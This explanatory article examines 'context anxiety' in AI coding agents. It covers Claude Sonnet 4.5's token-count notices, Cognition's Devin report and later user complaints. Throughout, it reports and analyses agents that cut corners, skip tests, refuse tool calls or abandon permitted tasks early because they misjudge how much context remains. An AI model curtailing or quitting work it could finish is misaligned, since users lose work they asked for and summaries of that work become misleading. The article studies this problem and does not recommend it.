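# "Context anxiety" in AI agents and the token counts they are shown

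## What a context window is and how an agent could know how full it is

Software builders use "context anxiety" to describe the habit some AI agents have of rushing, summarising or stopping early because they estimate that the space for their text is running out. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave an early account in its post *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025). It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new model from the AI company Anthropic, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its space was nearly used up, even when it had plenty left. Anthropic was also giving the model a running count of its remaining space, so it is unclear whether the model was reacting to the actual space left, the count it was shown or its own wrong estimate.

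### Tokens, windows and the agent loop

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Its vocabulary generally holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). The model writes by repeatedly computing the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including both input and output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists what counts: the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a request), every message, image, document and tool result, the tool definitions, the reply, and any reasoning the model writes before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's larger models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards have windows of 1 million.

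Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* briefly defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a request to read a file or run a test. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next request. The harness also assembles the prompts, and it manages the history because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the company's programming interface (API) is stateless, so the harness resends all past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. A file that the agent opened an hour ago still takes up room unless something removes it.

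Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a 200,000-token context window. Before the user types anything, instructions, notes from earlier sessions and project conventions take up 7,850 tokens. The user then sends a 45-token message asking for a bug fix. The agent reads four source files (6,900 tokens), searches the code, explains the fault, edits two files, runs the tests (1,200 tokens of output) and reports back. Together with the user's message, this work adds 11,835 tokens and brings the total to 19,685, about a tenth of the window. If every later fix added as many tokens, the sixteenth fix would bring the total to 197,210, and the seventeenth would not fit.

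Real sessions grow at comparable rates. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models chats of 101 to 115 turns that mixed programming exercises with scientific coding problems. Each exercise added 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and sessions with untrimmed histories ended at 230,000 to 430,000 tokens. Sessions can also grow in jumps. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, had an agent compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The agent's first request held 1,058 tokens, under 1% of a 200,000-token window. It then opened four documents at once, and its second request held 166,043 tokens, or 83% of the window.

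### What happens at the limit

If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error. If the input fits but the reply reaches the limit, Claude models from the 4.5 generation onwards stop writing at that point, and the API labels the reply as having exceeded the window. An agent with no way to handle these cases halts. The agent in He's test recorded a note after its first four documents, which took it to 168,242 tokens, and then opened the other four. Its next request held 332,821 tokens. The model had a 1-million-token window and finished the job, but a model limited to 200,000 tokens would have stopped at that request, halfway through.

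Most harnesses therefore step in earlier, usually with compaction. The harness replaces earlier history with a summary, and the same agent continues on the shortened text. Harnesses can also delete old tool results by a fixed rule, and models can be trained to compress their own past, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) identifies summarising as the current default in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Compaction may happen well before the nominal limit. When Busch and colleagues set Codex to a window of 200,000 tokens, it compacted at about 145,000.

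In Claude Code, a summary keeps the user's requests, important code snippets, errors and their fixes, and pending tasks, but loses the full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Busch and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that side constraints, the secondary conditions attached to a task, survive compaction only about 17% of the time. A context reset is more drastic. As Anthropic describes it in a post on long-running coding agents, the harness clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent from a written handoff, which has to contain everything the new agent needs.

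An agent has good reasons to change its behaviour as it nears the limit, though the same caution is a fault when the limit is far off. A rejected request can leave a program half-edited and unable to run, and a summary may omit a detail that the next step depends on. With a 200,000-token window, He's agent at 168,242 tokens could not have opened another document of 41,000 tokens, so it would have been sensible to put its notes in order and hand over. An agent has less reason to stop if the harness compacts the context automatically, because the work can continue past the limit, but good notes still help.

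### How a model could tell where it stands

An agent can most easily learn how full its context window is from a number in the text. A harness or an API can count the tokens exactly and insert the result, as Anthropic's API does for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) used a live usage indicator for the same purpose in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a report from the chip maker NVIDIA. Even a correct count can mislead if the API measures it against the full window but the harness compacts at three quarters of it, because the agent then has less room before compaction than the count suggests. The count also leaves out everything the model has written since the latest update.

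A model that isn't shown a token count has to estimate how full its window is from the conversation history. A long run of tool results, a summary in place of the first messages, or a user's remark that the session has lasted all afternoon can each suggest a full window. Such cues are hard to turn into a count. He's program prints an estimate beside each file the agent opens, at one token for every four characters. For one document the estimate is 27,465 tokens, while the API counts 41,260. A model using the same rule would undercount that file's tokens by about a third. It would also need to know the size of its window, and what it learned in training may be wrong for the product it runs in.

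Models can manage their history without being shown how much space is left in the context window. Busch and colleagues gave their models a compaction tool but no count of the remaining space, and Claude Opus used the tool three to four times a session. This is weak evidence that Opus could tell how full the window was, because the instructions recommended compaction after each substantial piece of work, and the harness added a reminder to review old tool results after every 20,000 new tokens or 25 rounds of tool calls. Opus could have compacted in response to finished tasks and reminders without estimating the remaining space.

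A model might also use position information inside its network to tell how full the window is. Transformers, the type of network behind these models, usually receive an explicit signal of each token's position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that even models without this signal carry a token's absolute position in their inner layers, though the sequences were only 1,024 tokens long. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a first layer can recover absolute position without the signal. Neither paper shows that a commercial model can turn position information into a usable count at 150,000 tokens. Such a count would also cover only the tokens used so far, so the model would still need to know the limit to work out how many remain.

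### Four quantities

Arguments about context anxiety go wrong easily because "the context left" can mean several things. Suppose that a coding agent has used 120,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and that its harness compacts at 145,000. The history cannot grow past that threshold, so the threshold is the limit in force. A counter that measures against the whole window shows 80,000 tokens left. The model, with a long and untidy history in front of it, writes that it has about 10,000. The remaining fix and its tests would take 18,000. (The figures are invented, apart from the threshold, which is roughly where Codex compacted.)

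| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True remaining context | Tokens that the agent can still use before it reaches the limit in force | 25,000 |
| Displayed remaining context | The number of remaining tokens that the model sees in its input, if any | 80,000 |
| Believed remaining context | The number that the model states or acts on | 10,000 |
| Tokens needed | What finishing the task would take | 18,000 |

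This agent could finish with 7,000 tokens to spare, but it can't according to its own figure, so it skips the tests and writes a closing summary. If it had relied on the displayed figure of 80,000, it would have finished, but partly by luck. With a 40,000-token task, relying on that figure would have led to a compaction halfway through.

The model decides whether to continue by comparing the context it believes remains, B, with its estimate of the tokens needed, N̂. Whether the work fits depends on the true remaining context, R, and the true need, N. An agent that stops for lack of room is mistaken when R ≥ N but B < N̂. This can happen because it underestimates the remaining context or because it overestimates the need. The agent in the example could have known that it had exactly 25,000 tokens left and still stopped, if it had estimated that the job needed 40,000. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion,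 Ross and colleagues, 2026) attributes context anxiety partly to the second error, misjudging what a task requires. Devoto and colleagues use a related term, "context pressure", for the ratio of what a task needs to what the window holds. This ratio doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it can be high even when the model keeps working without context anxiety.

The four quantities also differ in how well an outsider can observe them. A developer can work out the true figure from the API's usage reports and the harness's settings, and can read the displayed figure in the prompt. The number of tokens needed is known for certain only after the work is done, or in puzzles whose solutions have a known length. Belief is the hardest to measure, because the number a model gives when asked may differ from the one its behavior suggests. "Belief" here refers only to these numbers and implies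 nothing about experience.

### Context rot

Context rot, the loss of accuracy and recall as a window fills, can make work late in a long session worse regardless of any limit. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of context. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points, though one model lost nothing. Invented answers made up much of the decline. When asked about things absent from the documents, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fabricated answers 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

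Anthropic attributes the effect largely to length. A transformer relates every token to every other, making n² pairs for n tokens, and models see more short texts than long ones in training. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that explanation. In its tests, four of five models stayed at least 97% accurate with up to 4,000 tokens of neutral filler, but a few sentences that contradicted the evidence could eliminate most of a model's accuracy. The share of attention that stayed on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in accuracy loss, while length explained 2 to 8%. The five models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models that run commercial agents. If it does, coding sessions are prone to this loss because they accumulate outdated copies of the same file and the remains of abandoned fixes.

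Rot depends on what is in the window, while context anxiety depends on where the model thinks the limit is. Anthropic lists them as separate failures in its post on long-running agents, where it writes that models lose coherence as the window fills and that some also begin wrapping up as they near "what they believe is their context limit". An agent that suffers only from rot may forget an instruction from the third turn, or edit a function from an old copy, without considering how much space is left. An agent with context anxiety may recall everything and still leave out the tests. It is often impossible to tell from a transcript which occurred, since a missing feature looks the same whether the agent forgot it or dropped it to save room. A researcher has a better chance of separating them by keeping the history identical and changing only the displayed token count. Rot should stay roughly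 the same because the model is reading the same text, while early stopping caused by a belief about the limit should shift with the count, if the model believes it.

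## The running token counts given to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the same day Cognition described the model's early stopping in Devin. The model has a feature called "context awareness", which shows it how much of its context window is left. The launch announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, presents this feature as a complement to two tools for long sessions. Context editing deletes old tool results as the window fills, and a memory tool lets the model keep notes in files outside the window. In an internal test of agents that search for information, the two tools together improved performance by 39%. Anthropic gave no separate figure for context awareness.

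### What the model reads

Context awareness is text that Anthropic's API adds to the model's input. The system prompt of every request includes a token budget tag that contains only the size of the whole context window. After each tool call, the API adds a line such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining" in a tag labelled as a system warning, even when more than four fifths of the window is free. The label might suggest urgency to a model, though Anthropic reports no test of this.

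Developers don't have to turn on the token counts, and Anthropic tells them that they never send the tags themselves. A harness that logs only its own requests therefore doesn't record the counts. A developer who reads such a log to find out why an agent stopped early could easily miss that the model was receiving a countdown of its remaining tokens.

The usage figure includes image tokens. The API removes Sonnet 4.5's earlier reasoning from the window once the user sends a new message. If the notices also stop counting that reasoning, the usage figure can fall at the start of a new turn. Anthropic's *Key improvements over Sonnet 4* says the company adds small amounts of text to requests "to improve model performance" and does not bill for it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this text includes the notices.

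Three totals applied in October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. The standard budget was 200,000 tokens. Customers of Claude.ai Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's chat product, had 500,000. Organisations with high or custom usage limits could also request a 1-million-token window, then in beta. After 35,000 tokens of work, 165,000 remain in the standard window and 965,000 in the largest one. Cognition used the 1-million-token window to work around Devin's early stopping. Anthropic ended that beta for Sonnet 4.5 on 30 April 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. This left the model with 200,000 tokens on the API.

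### A run of four tool calls

Suppose that an agent running on Sonnet 4.5 has to repair a fault in a billing program. The system prompt, tool definitions and user's request take up 9,000 tokens. At this point the model has seen the total of 200,000 but no usage figure, because the first update comes after the first tool call. The run might then go as follows. (The figures are invented, and they ignore the few tokens that the notices themselves take up.)

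| Tool call | Model writes | Tool returns | Used | Remaining, as shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the main source file | 500 | 25,500 | 35,000 | 165,000 |
| Read three related files | 1,000 | 44,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Edit the faulty function | 5,500 | 500 | 86,000 | 114,000 |
| Run the full test suite | 300 | 33,700 | 120,000 | 80,000 |

The model is shown how many tokens a step used only after the step is finished. When it requested the three related files, its latest notice showed 165,000 tokens remaining but didn't indicate that the files would use more than a quarter of them. After the test run, it could write several thousand tokens of analysis while the latest figure was still 80,000. A long answer without tool calls doesn't trigger an update.

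If the earlier notices stay in the history, the model can also read a trend from them. The number of remaining tokens fell from 165,000 to 80,000 over three calls, or about 28,000 per call, and at that rate fewer than three more calls would fit. But the remaining work may be a two-line correction and a rerun of one test, which would take perhaps 2,000 tokens. The model would then overestimate what it needed, because it had assumed that a small repair would use as many tokens per call as reading large files.

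### The stated purpose

Anthropic introduced the count so that the model wouldn't have to guess how many tokens it had left. In October 2025, Anthropic said it had trained Claude to use the count to persist in a task "until the very end", and compared a model without the count to a contestant on a cooking show without a clock. The company also wrote on its page about the improvements in Sonnet 4.5 that the running count helps "prevent premature task abandonment".

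Anthropic was therefore offering the running count as a remedy for much the same behaviour that Cognition was reporting. Both could be right, since a model might abandon fewer tasks with a count than without one and still abandon enough to trouble the builders of a coding agent. Testing this would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the notices. Anthropic's documentation of the feature reports no such comparison, and the company has published no measurement to support its claim that the count helps its own model.

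On 23 June 2026 the documentation still contained the cooking show comparison and the statement about training. A week later, Anthropic claimed only that the count lets the model manage long tasks based on the space remaining instead of guessing. Anthropic had shortened much of the page at the same time, so it may have cut these lines for brevity rather than because it had changed its mind.

### The warning in Anthropic's prompting guide

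By 27 October 2025, Anthropic was advising developers in its prompting guide to tell Claude if their harness compacts the history or lets the model save its work to files, as Claude Code does. Otherwise, Anthropic wrote, Claude may sometimes "naturally try to wrap up work" as it approaches the limit.

The guide included a sample prompt to prevent this. It begins by telling the model that the harness will compact the window automatically as it fills, so that work can continue indefinitely. The model can't learn this from the count. The prompt then says not to stop early "due to token budget concerns", and to save progress to memory before the window refreshes. The remaining sentences tell the model to complete tasks fully even when the end of the budget is near, and never to stop one early "regardless of the context remaining".

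This wording suits only a harness that compacts the context. Without compaction, the opening statement is false, and an agent that follows the rest may reach the limit with a program half edited. For very long tasks, another sample in the guide encourages the model to use all of its context but warns it not to run out with "significant uncommitted work", meaning changes it hasn't yet saved to the project's history. That sample would be safer when the work can't continue past the context window. The guide also suggests developers consider starting a fresh window instead of compacting, because Sonnet 4.5 is good at picking up the state of a project from its files.

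Anthropic's descriptions of the model persisting and wrapping up work are compatible if the model treats the end of the window as the end of the job. It would then use most of its room, as trained, and finish the work before the window ran out. That makes sense unless the harness is about to make more room. Anthropic's guide only partly supports Cognition's account, because Cognition describes shortcuts taken with plenty of room left, while the guide mentions only wrapping up near the limit. The guide gives no test results for its sample wording, so it doesn't show how often such a prompt works.

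### Why a correct count can mislead

The API has information about the size of the window and the length of each request, but not about what a developer's harness will do when the window fills. Anthropic began offering compaction on its own servers in February 2026, but only for models from the 4.6 generation onwards, so with Sonnet 4.5 the harness has to do it. The notices always count down to the end of the current window, and any information about what happens next has to come from the prompt.

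The billing example shows how far this can put a plan out. After the fourth tool call the notice gives 80,000 tokens. Suppose that the harness compacts at 145,000, and that the summary, instructions and tool definitions take up 15,000 tokens afterwards. Write W for the window, U for the tokens used, C for the compaction threshold and S for what remains after a compaction. The notice shows

W − U = 200,000 − 120,000 = 80,000.

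The room for further work after k compactions is

(C − U) + k(C − S) = 25,000 + k × 130,000.

The model has 25,000 tokens left to work with if there is no compaction, and 155,000 if there is one. If the rest of the job needs 150,000 tokens, one compaction is enough to finish it. A model that assumes 80,000 tokens are all it will ever have would conclude that it can't do nearly half the work, and might start to cut features or tests. If it had continued, the first notice after the compaction would have shown about 185,000 tokens remaining.

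The notice also overstates the room left before the next compaction, so the model may put off writing its notes until it's too late. Anthropic's sample prompt addresses the fear of running out but doesn't fix this problem, because it asks the model to save its progress as it approaches the "token budget limit". At compaction the count would still show 55,000 tokens remaining, so the model would have little reason to think it was near the limit. A developer whose harness compacts early would do better to state the compaction threshold in the prompt as well.

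### Which models receive the notices

Anthropic's models come in several lines, from the small Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable and Mythos. Dated copies of Anthropic's documentation page on context windows show which models the company listed as having context awareness.

| Copy | Listed as receiving the notices | Listed as not receiving them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 27 October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | None named |
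| Anthropic, February 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | None named |
| Anthropic, 23 June 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | None named |
| Anthropic, 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 | "Newer models", with Opus 4.7 and later, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 named |
| Anthropic, 22 October 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 and later, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1 |
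| Anthropic, 25 November 2026 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Every other model |

The February text was probably written between the 7th and the 17th, because it covers a faster mode that Anthropic launched on 7 February but not Sonnet 4.6, which came out on 17 February.

None of these copies lists an Opus model as receiving the notices. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the February text could have included both. It describes Opus 4.6's context window in another passage but names only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 under context awareness. The copies from June and October 2026 neither include nor exclude these two Opus models, and the November text excludes them along with every other model.

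Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* contradicts this for Opus 4.5. A copy from 25 December 2025 lists context awareness as available in six models: Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The list is probably a mistake. The same six names follow the entries for the memory tool and context editing, so someone may have copied the line from there. It also includes models that Anthropic released months before it announced the feature, which it had described as built into Sonnet 4.5. In early 2026, when Opus 4.5 was already on sale, a non-Anthropic coding agent's documentation on Docs.rs, which hosts manuals for Rust code, named only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as having the feature.

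Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore probably never received the notices, though the conflicting page leaves some doubt about Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 stops early less often than Sonnet 4.5, the reason could be better training or the absence of a countdown.

No copy of the documentation shows Opus 4.7 and later models with the notices, so there is no sign that the notices were withdrawn from them. Only Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 appeared on the list and were later removed, between 22 October and 25 November 2026. The new wording reads more like a correction than a withdrawal, because Anthropic writes that "only" Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have context awareness and doesn't say that any other model used to have it. The earlier text was also inconsistent, which suggests confusion about the facts. On 30 June it stated that newer models don't receive the tags, but it listed Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had launched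 that day.

There is also some evidence for a withdrawal. The June copies gave the budget of Sonnet 4.6 as 1 million tokens, and on 23 June Anthropic changed the sample notice to show 35,000 tokens used and 965,000 remaining. Such details are less likely to be a careless mistake than a name added to a list. Because the API inserts the text, Anthropic could also have switched it off without developers doing anything.

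The release notes don't settle the question. They have no entry on the notices up to 9 November 2026, but they have none for the addition of Sonnet 4.6 either, so Anthropic may not record such changes there. The November wording also names Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, so the change may have come after that date. Anthropic gives no reason for the change.

If the November text corrects an error, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 never received a running token count from the API, so such a count can't explain any early stopping in those models. If Anthropic instead switched the notices off, the same model may have behaved differently before and after the change, and researchers studying early stopping shouldn't average results from the two periods.

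Anthropic now refers developers to task budgets if they want to show a model a countdown. These are optional token allowances that developers set themselves. Anthropic's *Task budgets* states that they are unavailable for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, so according to the November 2026 documentation, the API gives those three models neither the automatic notices nor a task budget countdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Sonnet 4.5 on the company's API, which leaves Haiku 4.5 as the only model there that still receives the automatic notices.

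## Cognition's Devin, September 2025, and other builders' reports

Cognition rebuilt Devin for Sonnet 4.5 because the new model behaved in ways the old harness wasn't designed for. The rebuilt agent was twice as fast and scored 12% higher on the company's Junior Developer Evals. In its post about the work, Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. The company called the harm this awareness could do "context anxiety."

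Cognition put the phrase in quotation marks and credited nobody, so it may have borrowed a name already in use. Other writers have since used it in other senses. Igbinedion and colleagues call it an informal name and apply it to models that give up on solvable problems out of premature self-doubt. Devoto and colleagues credit the term to Igbinedion and colleagues but use it for models that compact their history while space remains. In *Growing code*, a developer who worked with both Codex and Sonnet 4.5 used the phrase for his own fear that the context window would run out before the job was done.

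### What Devin did

As Sonnet 4.5 neared the limit of its context window, it began to summarise its progress unprompted and became more decisive about fixes that would close a task. Both habits make sense for an agent that really is running out of context. But Cognition complained that the model also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it wrongly estimated that it was near the limit. Cognition gives no example of such a task and doesn't explain how it knew what the model estimated. It could have found the estimates in the model's replies or reasoning, or asked the model directly.

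The model also used the file system as memory without being told to. It created files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md for the user and for its own later reference, and did so more as its context window filled. When Cognition tried relying on these notes in place of some of its own memory management, performance fell. The model sometimes left out important details when it paraphrased the task, and later could not identify what was missing. In some sessions it used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

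Cognition also reports that the model tended to write more summary tokens "the shorter the context window", which could mean the size of the window or the space left in it. If it means the space left, writing summaries makes the shortage worse. An agent with 20,000 tokens left uses a fifth of them on a 4,000-token summary, and the harness may then produce another summary anyway. Anthropic launched its memory tool on the same day as the model, so it had probably trained the model to take notes. That could explain why the model wrote notes, but not why it wrote more of them as the window filled.

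Sonnet 4.5 often ran several commands or opened several files at once, which used up the context window faster and, in Cognition's account, led to the context anxiety. It did this freely early in the window but more cautiously near the limit. Cognition took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would produce.

A simpler explanation for the caution is that a model opening four files one at a time can stop after the second if they turn out to be large, while a model that requests all four at once can't see the size of any before they all load. Four files of 12,000 tokens each fit easily when 150,000 tokens are left, but they would overrun the window by 8,000 if only 40,000 were left. Caution near the limit would therefore make sense even for a model that couldn't predict the size of a file.

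### Reminders, then a larger window

Cognition first tried to override the early stopping with forceful instructions. Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough, and it had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition doesn't quote the reminders or explain why their position mattered. The reason may partly be distance, since a reminder at the end of the prompt is much closer to where the model is writing than an opening instruction followed by, say, 120,000 tokens of source files and test output.

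The third remedy, which surprised Cognition, was to enable the beta version of the 1-million-token window but cap Devin's usage at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts. The table shows what changes and what doesn't, assuming nothing stops the agent before the cap.

| Tokens used | Left in a 200,000-token window | Left in a 1-million-token window | Left before the 200,000-token cap |
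|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 950,000 | 150,000 |
| 120,000 | 80,000 | 880,000 | 80,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 0 |

At 120,000 tokens used, the ordinary window leaves 80,000 and the large one leaves 880,000, but the cap limits Devin to 80,000 more in either case. The history that the model reads is also the same, apart from any notices about its size. If the behaviour still changes, the true remaining context can't be the cause. The cause is more likely to be the displayed number, or whatever the model infers about the size of its window.

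The remedy doesn't show whether the model overestimated the work left or underestimated its remaining room, because an extra 800,000 tokens is enough to outweigh a large error in either estimate. Suppose that the rest of a task needs 60,000 tokens and the model estimates 90,000. If it were shown 80,000 remaining tokens, it would conclude that the work doesn't fit and start cutting. If it were shown 880,000, it would carry on and finish with 20,000 of the actual 80,000 to spare. The same change would also help a model that judged the task correctly but thought it had only 30,000 tokens left.

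Cognition's trick replaced one wrong estimate of the remaining space with another. A model that relies on the larger figure always overestimates its remaining space by 800,000 tokens, and at the cap four fifths of the window still appears free. This does no harm if the task fits under the cap. But if the task needs another 110,000 tokens at the 120,000 mark, the model will reach the cap with 30,000 tokens of work left and will have had no reason to save its progress. Devin had its own compacting and summarising systems to handle this, but the trick would be risky in a harness that simply halted at the cap.

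### Whether Devin's requests carried the token counts

Cognition doesn't mention the running counts that Anthropic's API gives Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear whether Devin's requests included them. Cognition's engineers may have overlooked the counts, or the preview version of the model may have lacked the feature. On the day the model was released, Marcu (2025) wrote in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* that Cognition had been testing it internally "over the past few days".

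The success of the larger window suggests that the model's input included the counts. Enabling a beta is a setting on the request, and a model can respond only to its input. If that input had stayed the same, the change in behaviour would have no obvious cause. The notices would explain it, since the total they give would have risen from 200,000 to 1 million. Alternatively, Cognition may have mentioned the larger window in its own prompt, or Anthropic may have run the beta on a differently configured version of the model. Cognition may also have left its reminders in place, in which case they account for some of the improvement.

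If the notices were present, the model stopped early even though it could read a correct count. After using 120,000 tokens, it would have seen that 80,000 remained. It might have overestimated what the task still needed, or it might have treated the end of the window as the end of the job and started wrapping up too soon. Either could happen even if the model knew how much room remained, but Cognition reports that it was wrong about this.

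### The precise underestimates

According to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". "Precise" could mean that the model gave figures down to the last token, or that it was wrong by a similar amount each time. Cognition gives no examples, so several explanations are possible.

If the preview had no notices, the model had to guess its remaining room from the conversation. Guessing explains why its estimates were wrong, but not why they were always too low. The rule of thumb in He's tutorial undercounted a document's tokens by about a third, so a model using it would overestimate its remaining room. To underestimate it, the model would have to overcount the tokens already used, perhaps by treating a long session as fuller than it was.

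A difference in counting could explain why the model's estimates were both consistently low and precise. Suppose Devin's standing instructions and tool definitions take up 15,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and Cognition counted only the conversation. After 105,000 tokens of conversation, Cognition would expect 95,000 to remain, while a notice would correctly show 80,000. The model's estimate would always seem 15,000 tokens too low, though the mistake would be Cognition's. That mistake would be surprising, because Anthropic's API returns the number of input tokens with each response.

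The model could also have repeated an outdated figure. Suppose the latest notice shows 50,000 tokens remaining and the harness then deletes 40,000 tokens of old test output. The true figure rises to 90,000, but the notice still shows 50,000 until the next tool call updates it. An estimate copied from that notice would be precise but far too low. However, such errors would appear after a deletion and disappear at the next update, so they would be less consistent than Cognition suggests.

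If a model based its estimates on a window smaller than the real one, they would be wrong by a constant amount. With a limit of 160,000 tokens instead of 200,000, for example, its estimate of the remaining room would always be 40,000 too low. To be this precise, the model would need a good count of the tokens used, but the notices that give this count also give the true total. The explanation is more plausible if Cognition saw the underestimates with the 1,000,000-token window enabled. A model that still based its estimates on 200,000 tokens would then be 800,000 too low, but it would have no reason to behave as if it had plenty of room.

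Finally, the model may have made the figure up. A language model can answer "23,417" without any basis, and the precision makes the answer look like a measurement. Cognition could have checked by asking the same question several times from the same history, because an invented figure should vary more than one copied from the text. Invention alone wouldn't explain why the answers were always too low.

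Comparing a dozen of the model's estimates with the API's usage reports would rule out some of these explanations. A constant shortfall would suggest uncounted tokens or an assumed smaller window, while a shortfall that appeared only after the harness trimmed the history would suggest an outdated notice. The size of the error also matters, because an agent that underestimates its remaining tokens by 2,000 will seldom change its plans, but one that underestimates them by 60,000 may skip its tests.

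### How far the Devin report goes

Cognition doesn't say how many sessions it examined or how often the model cut work short, and it reports no comparison that isolates the behaviour. The 18% gain in planning and the 12% gain in its end-to-end tests came with both a new model and a reworked harness, so they can't be used to measure how much early stopping hurt performance or how much each remedy helped. A fair test would compare two sets of Devin runs with the same tasks, prompts and cap, and enable the larger window in only one set.

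A few days of internal testing is also a short time to tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from one harness. Still, Cognition was recommending the new model to its customers, so it had little to gain by inventing a flaw in it. Its report is good evidence that the early stopping happened and that engineers found it troublesome enough to work around, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

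### Other reports about Claude

Few other builders have published first-hand accounts linking early stopping to a model's estimate of its remaining context. The account most similar to Cognition's is about Claude Code, and it is second-hand. *The Warning That Wasn't a Warning* (2026) is a diary entry Claude wrote in February 2026 for a user named Floren, who had asked why Anthropic removed a token counter from the product. Claude describes lines showing token usage after every tool result, starting when the session had used only 19,000 of 200,000 tokens. Claude claims that these lines made the model reluctant to read files or make changes even with 90% of the context window free.

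Claude had no such counter in its own session. After looking the matter up, it cited a complaint on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and said Anthropic had closed the complaint without planning a change. The entry attributes the reluctance to fear, but a model's account of how a label would affect it isn't evidence of what happened in other sessions. Claude also proposed a format with a neutral label, one update per reply and a request to alert the user at 80% usage. Neither Claude nor Floren reports testing it.

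Dustin's AI Lab's *What Anthropic Did This Time* (2026) relays a more unusual complaint from Reddit in April 2026. Users noticed that Claude was giving shorter answers, refusing tool calls and stopping in the middle of tasks to recommend a new session. In their logs, they found the line "40000 tokens left" in the system prompt. According to the blog, this number was fixed and unrelated to the user's actual remaining usage.

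If that is accurate, a falsely low number caused the early stopping these users saw, whereas Cognition had removed early stopping with a falsely high one. But the blog doesn't name the model or reproduce a session in which the number stayed the same while the context grew. "Usage" could also mean the allowance in a user's subscription, which is separate from the context window. The blog accuses Anthropic of inventing the shortage to influence Claude, but offers no evidence that the company intended this.

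Claude has also talked about tokens where it probably had no count from the API. In an April 2026 Hacker News thread titled *Issue*, about a decline in Claude Code, the user summarity reported that Opus 4.6 had begun to write phrases such as "I've been burning too many tokens" and "this has taken too many turns" in Copilot and other products. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation excludes Opus 4.6 from the running counts, which don't include turns anyway. The remarks could have come from text that the products added, the length of the history, or habits learned in training.

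Other comments in the thread point to causes unrelated to the context window. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own reasoning length since 9 February, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting to medium on 3 March. Less reasoning could produce hasty fixes however much of the window was left. Claude suggested that one user, kator, go to bed, and gave reminders that only so many days remained. Kator suspected that it had picked up on a work deadline. Several people who broke their work into small, well-specified steps had noticed no decline.

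Two users in the thread linked the decline to the 1-million-token window. One switched it off and found that the model returned to roughly its earlier level. Context rot could explain why this looks like the opposite of Cognition's experience. Cognition never let its sessions grow past 200,000 tokens, but the users in the thread may have.

In a press report, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found hundreds of Reddit complaints about these suggestions to go to bed and wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the cause. Long sessions fill the context window and also run late into the night, so the suggestions are weak evidence of how much room the model thinks it has.

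Some developers have written rules against overreacting to context-usage figures. *Token Warning Interpretation*, a guide to working with coding agents, calls it a mistake to treat "88% context used" as a hard stop in the middle of an audit. If the remaining work won't fit, the guide recommends handing it to a subagent, a helper with its own context window. It also warns against skipping relevant files to save tokens, because the resulting errors outweigh the savings. The rules suggest that the author had seen agents make these mistakes, though the guide doesn't describe a specific session.

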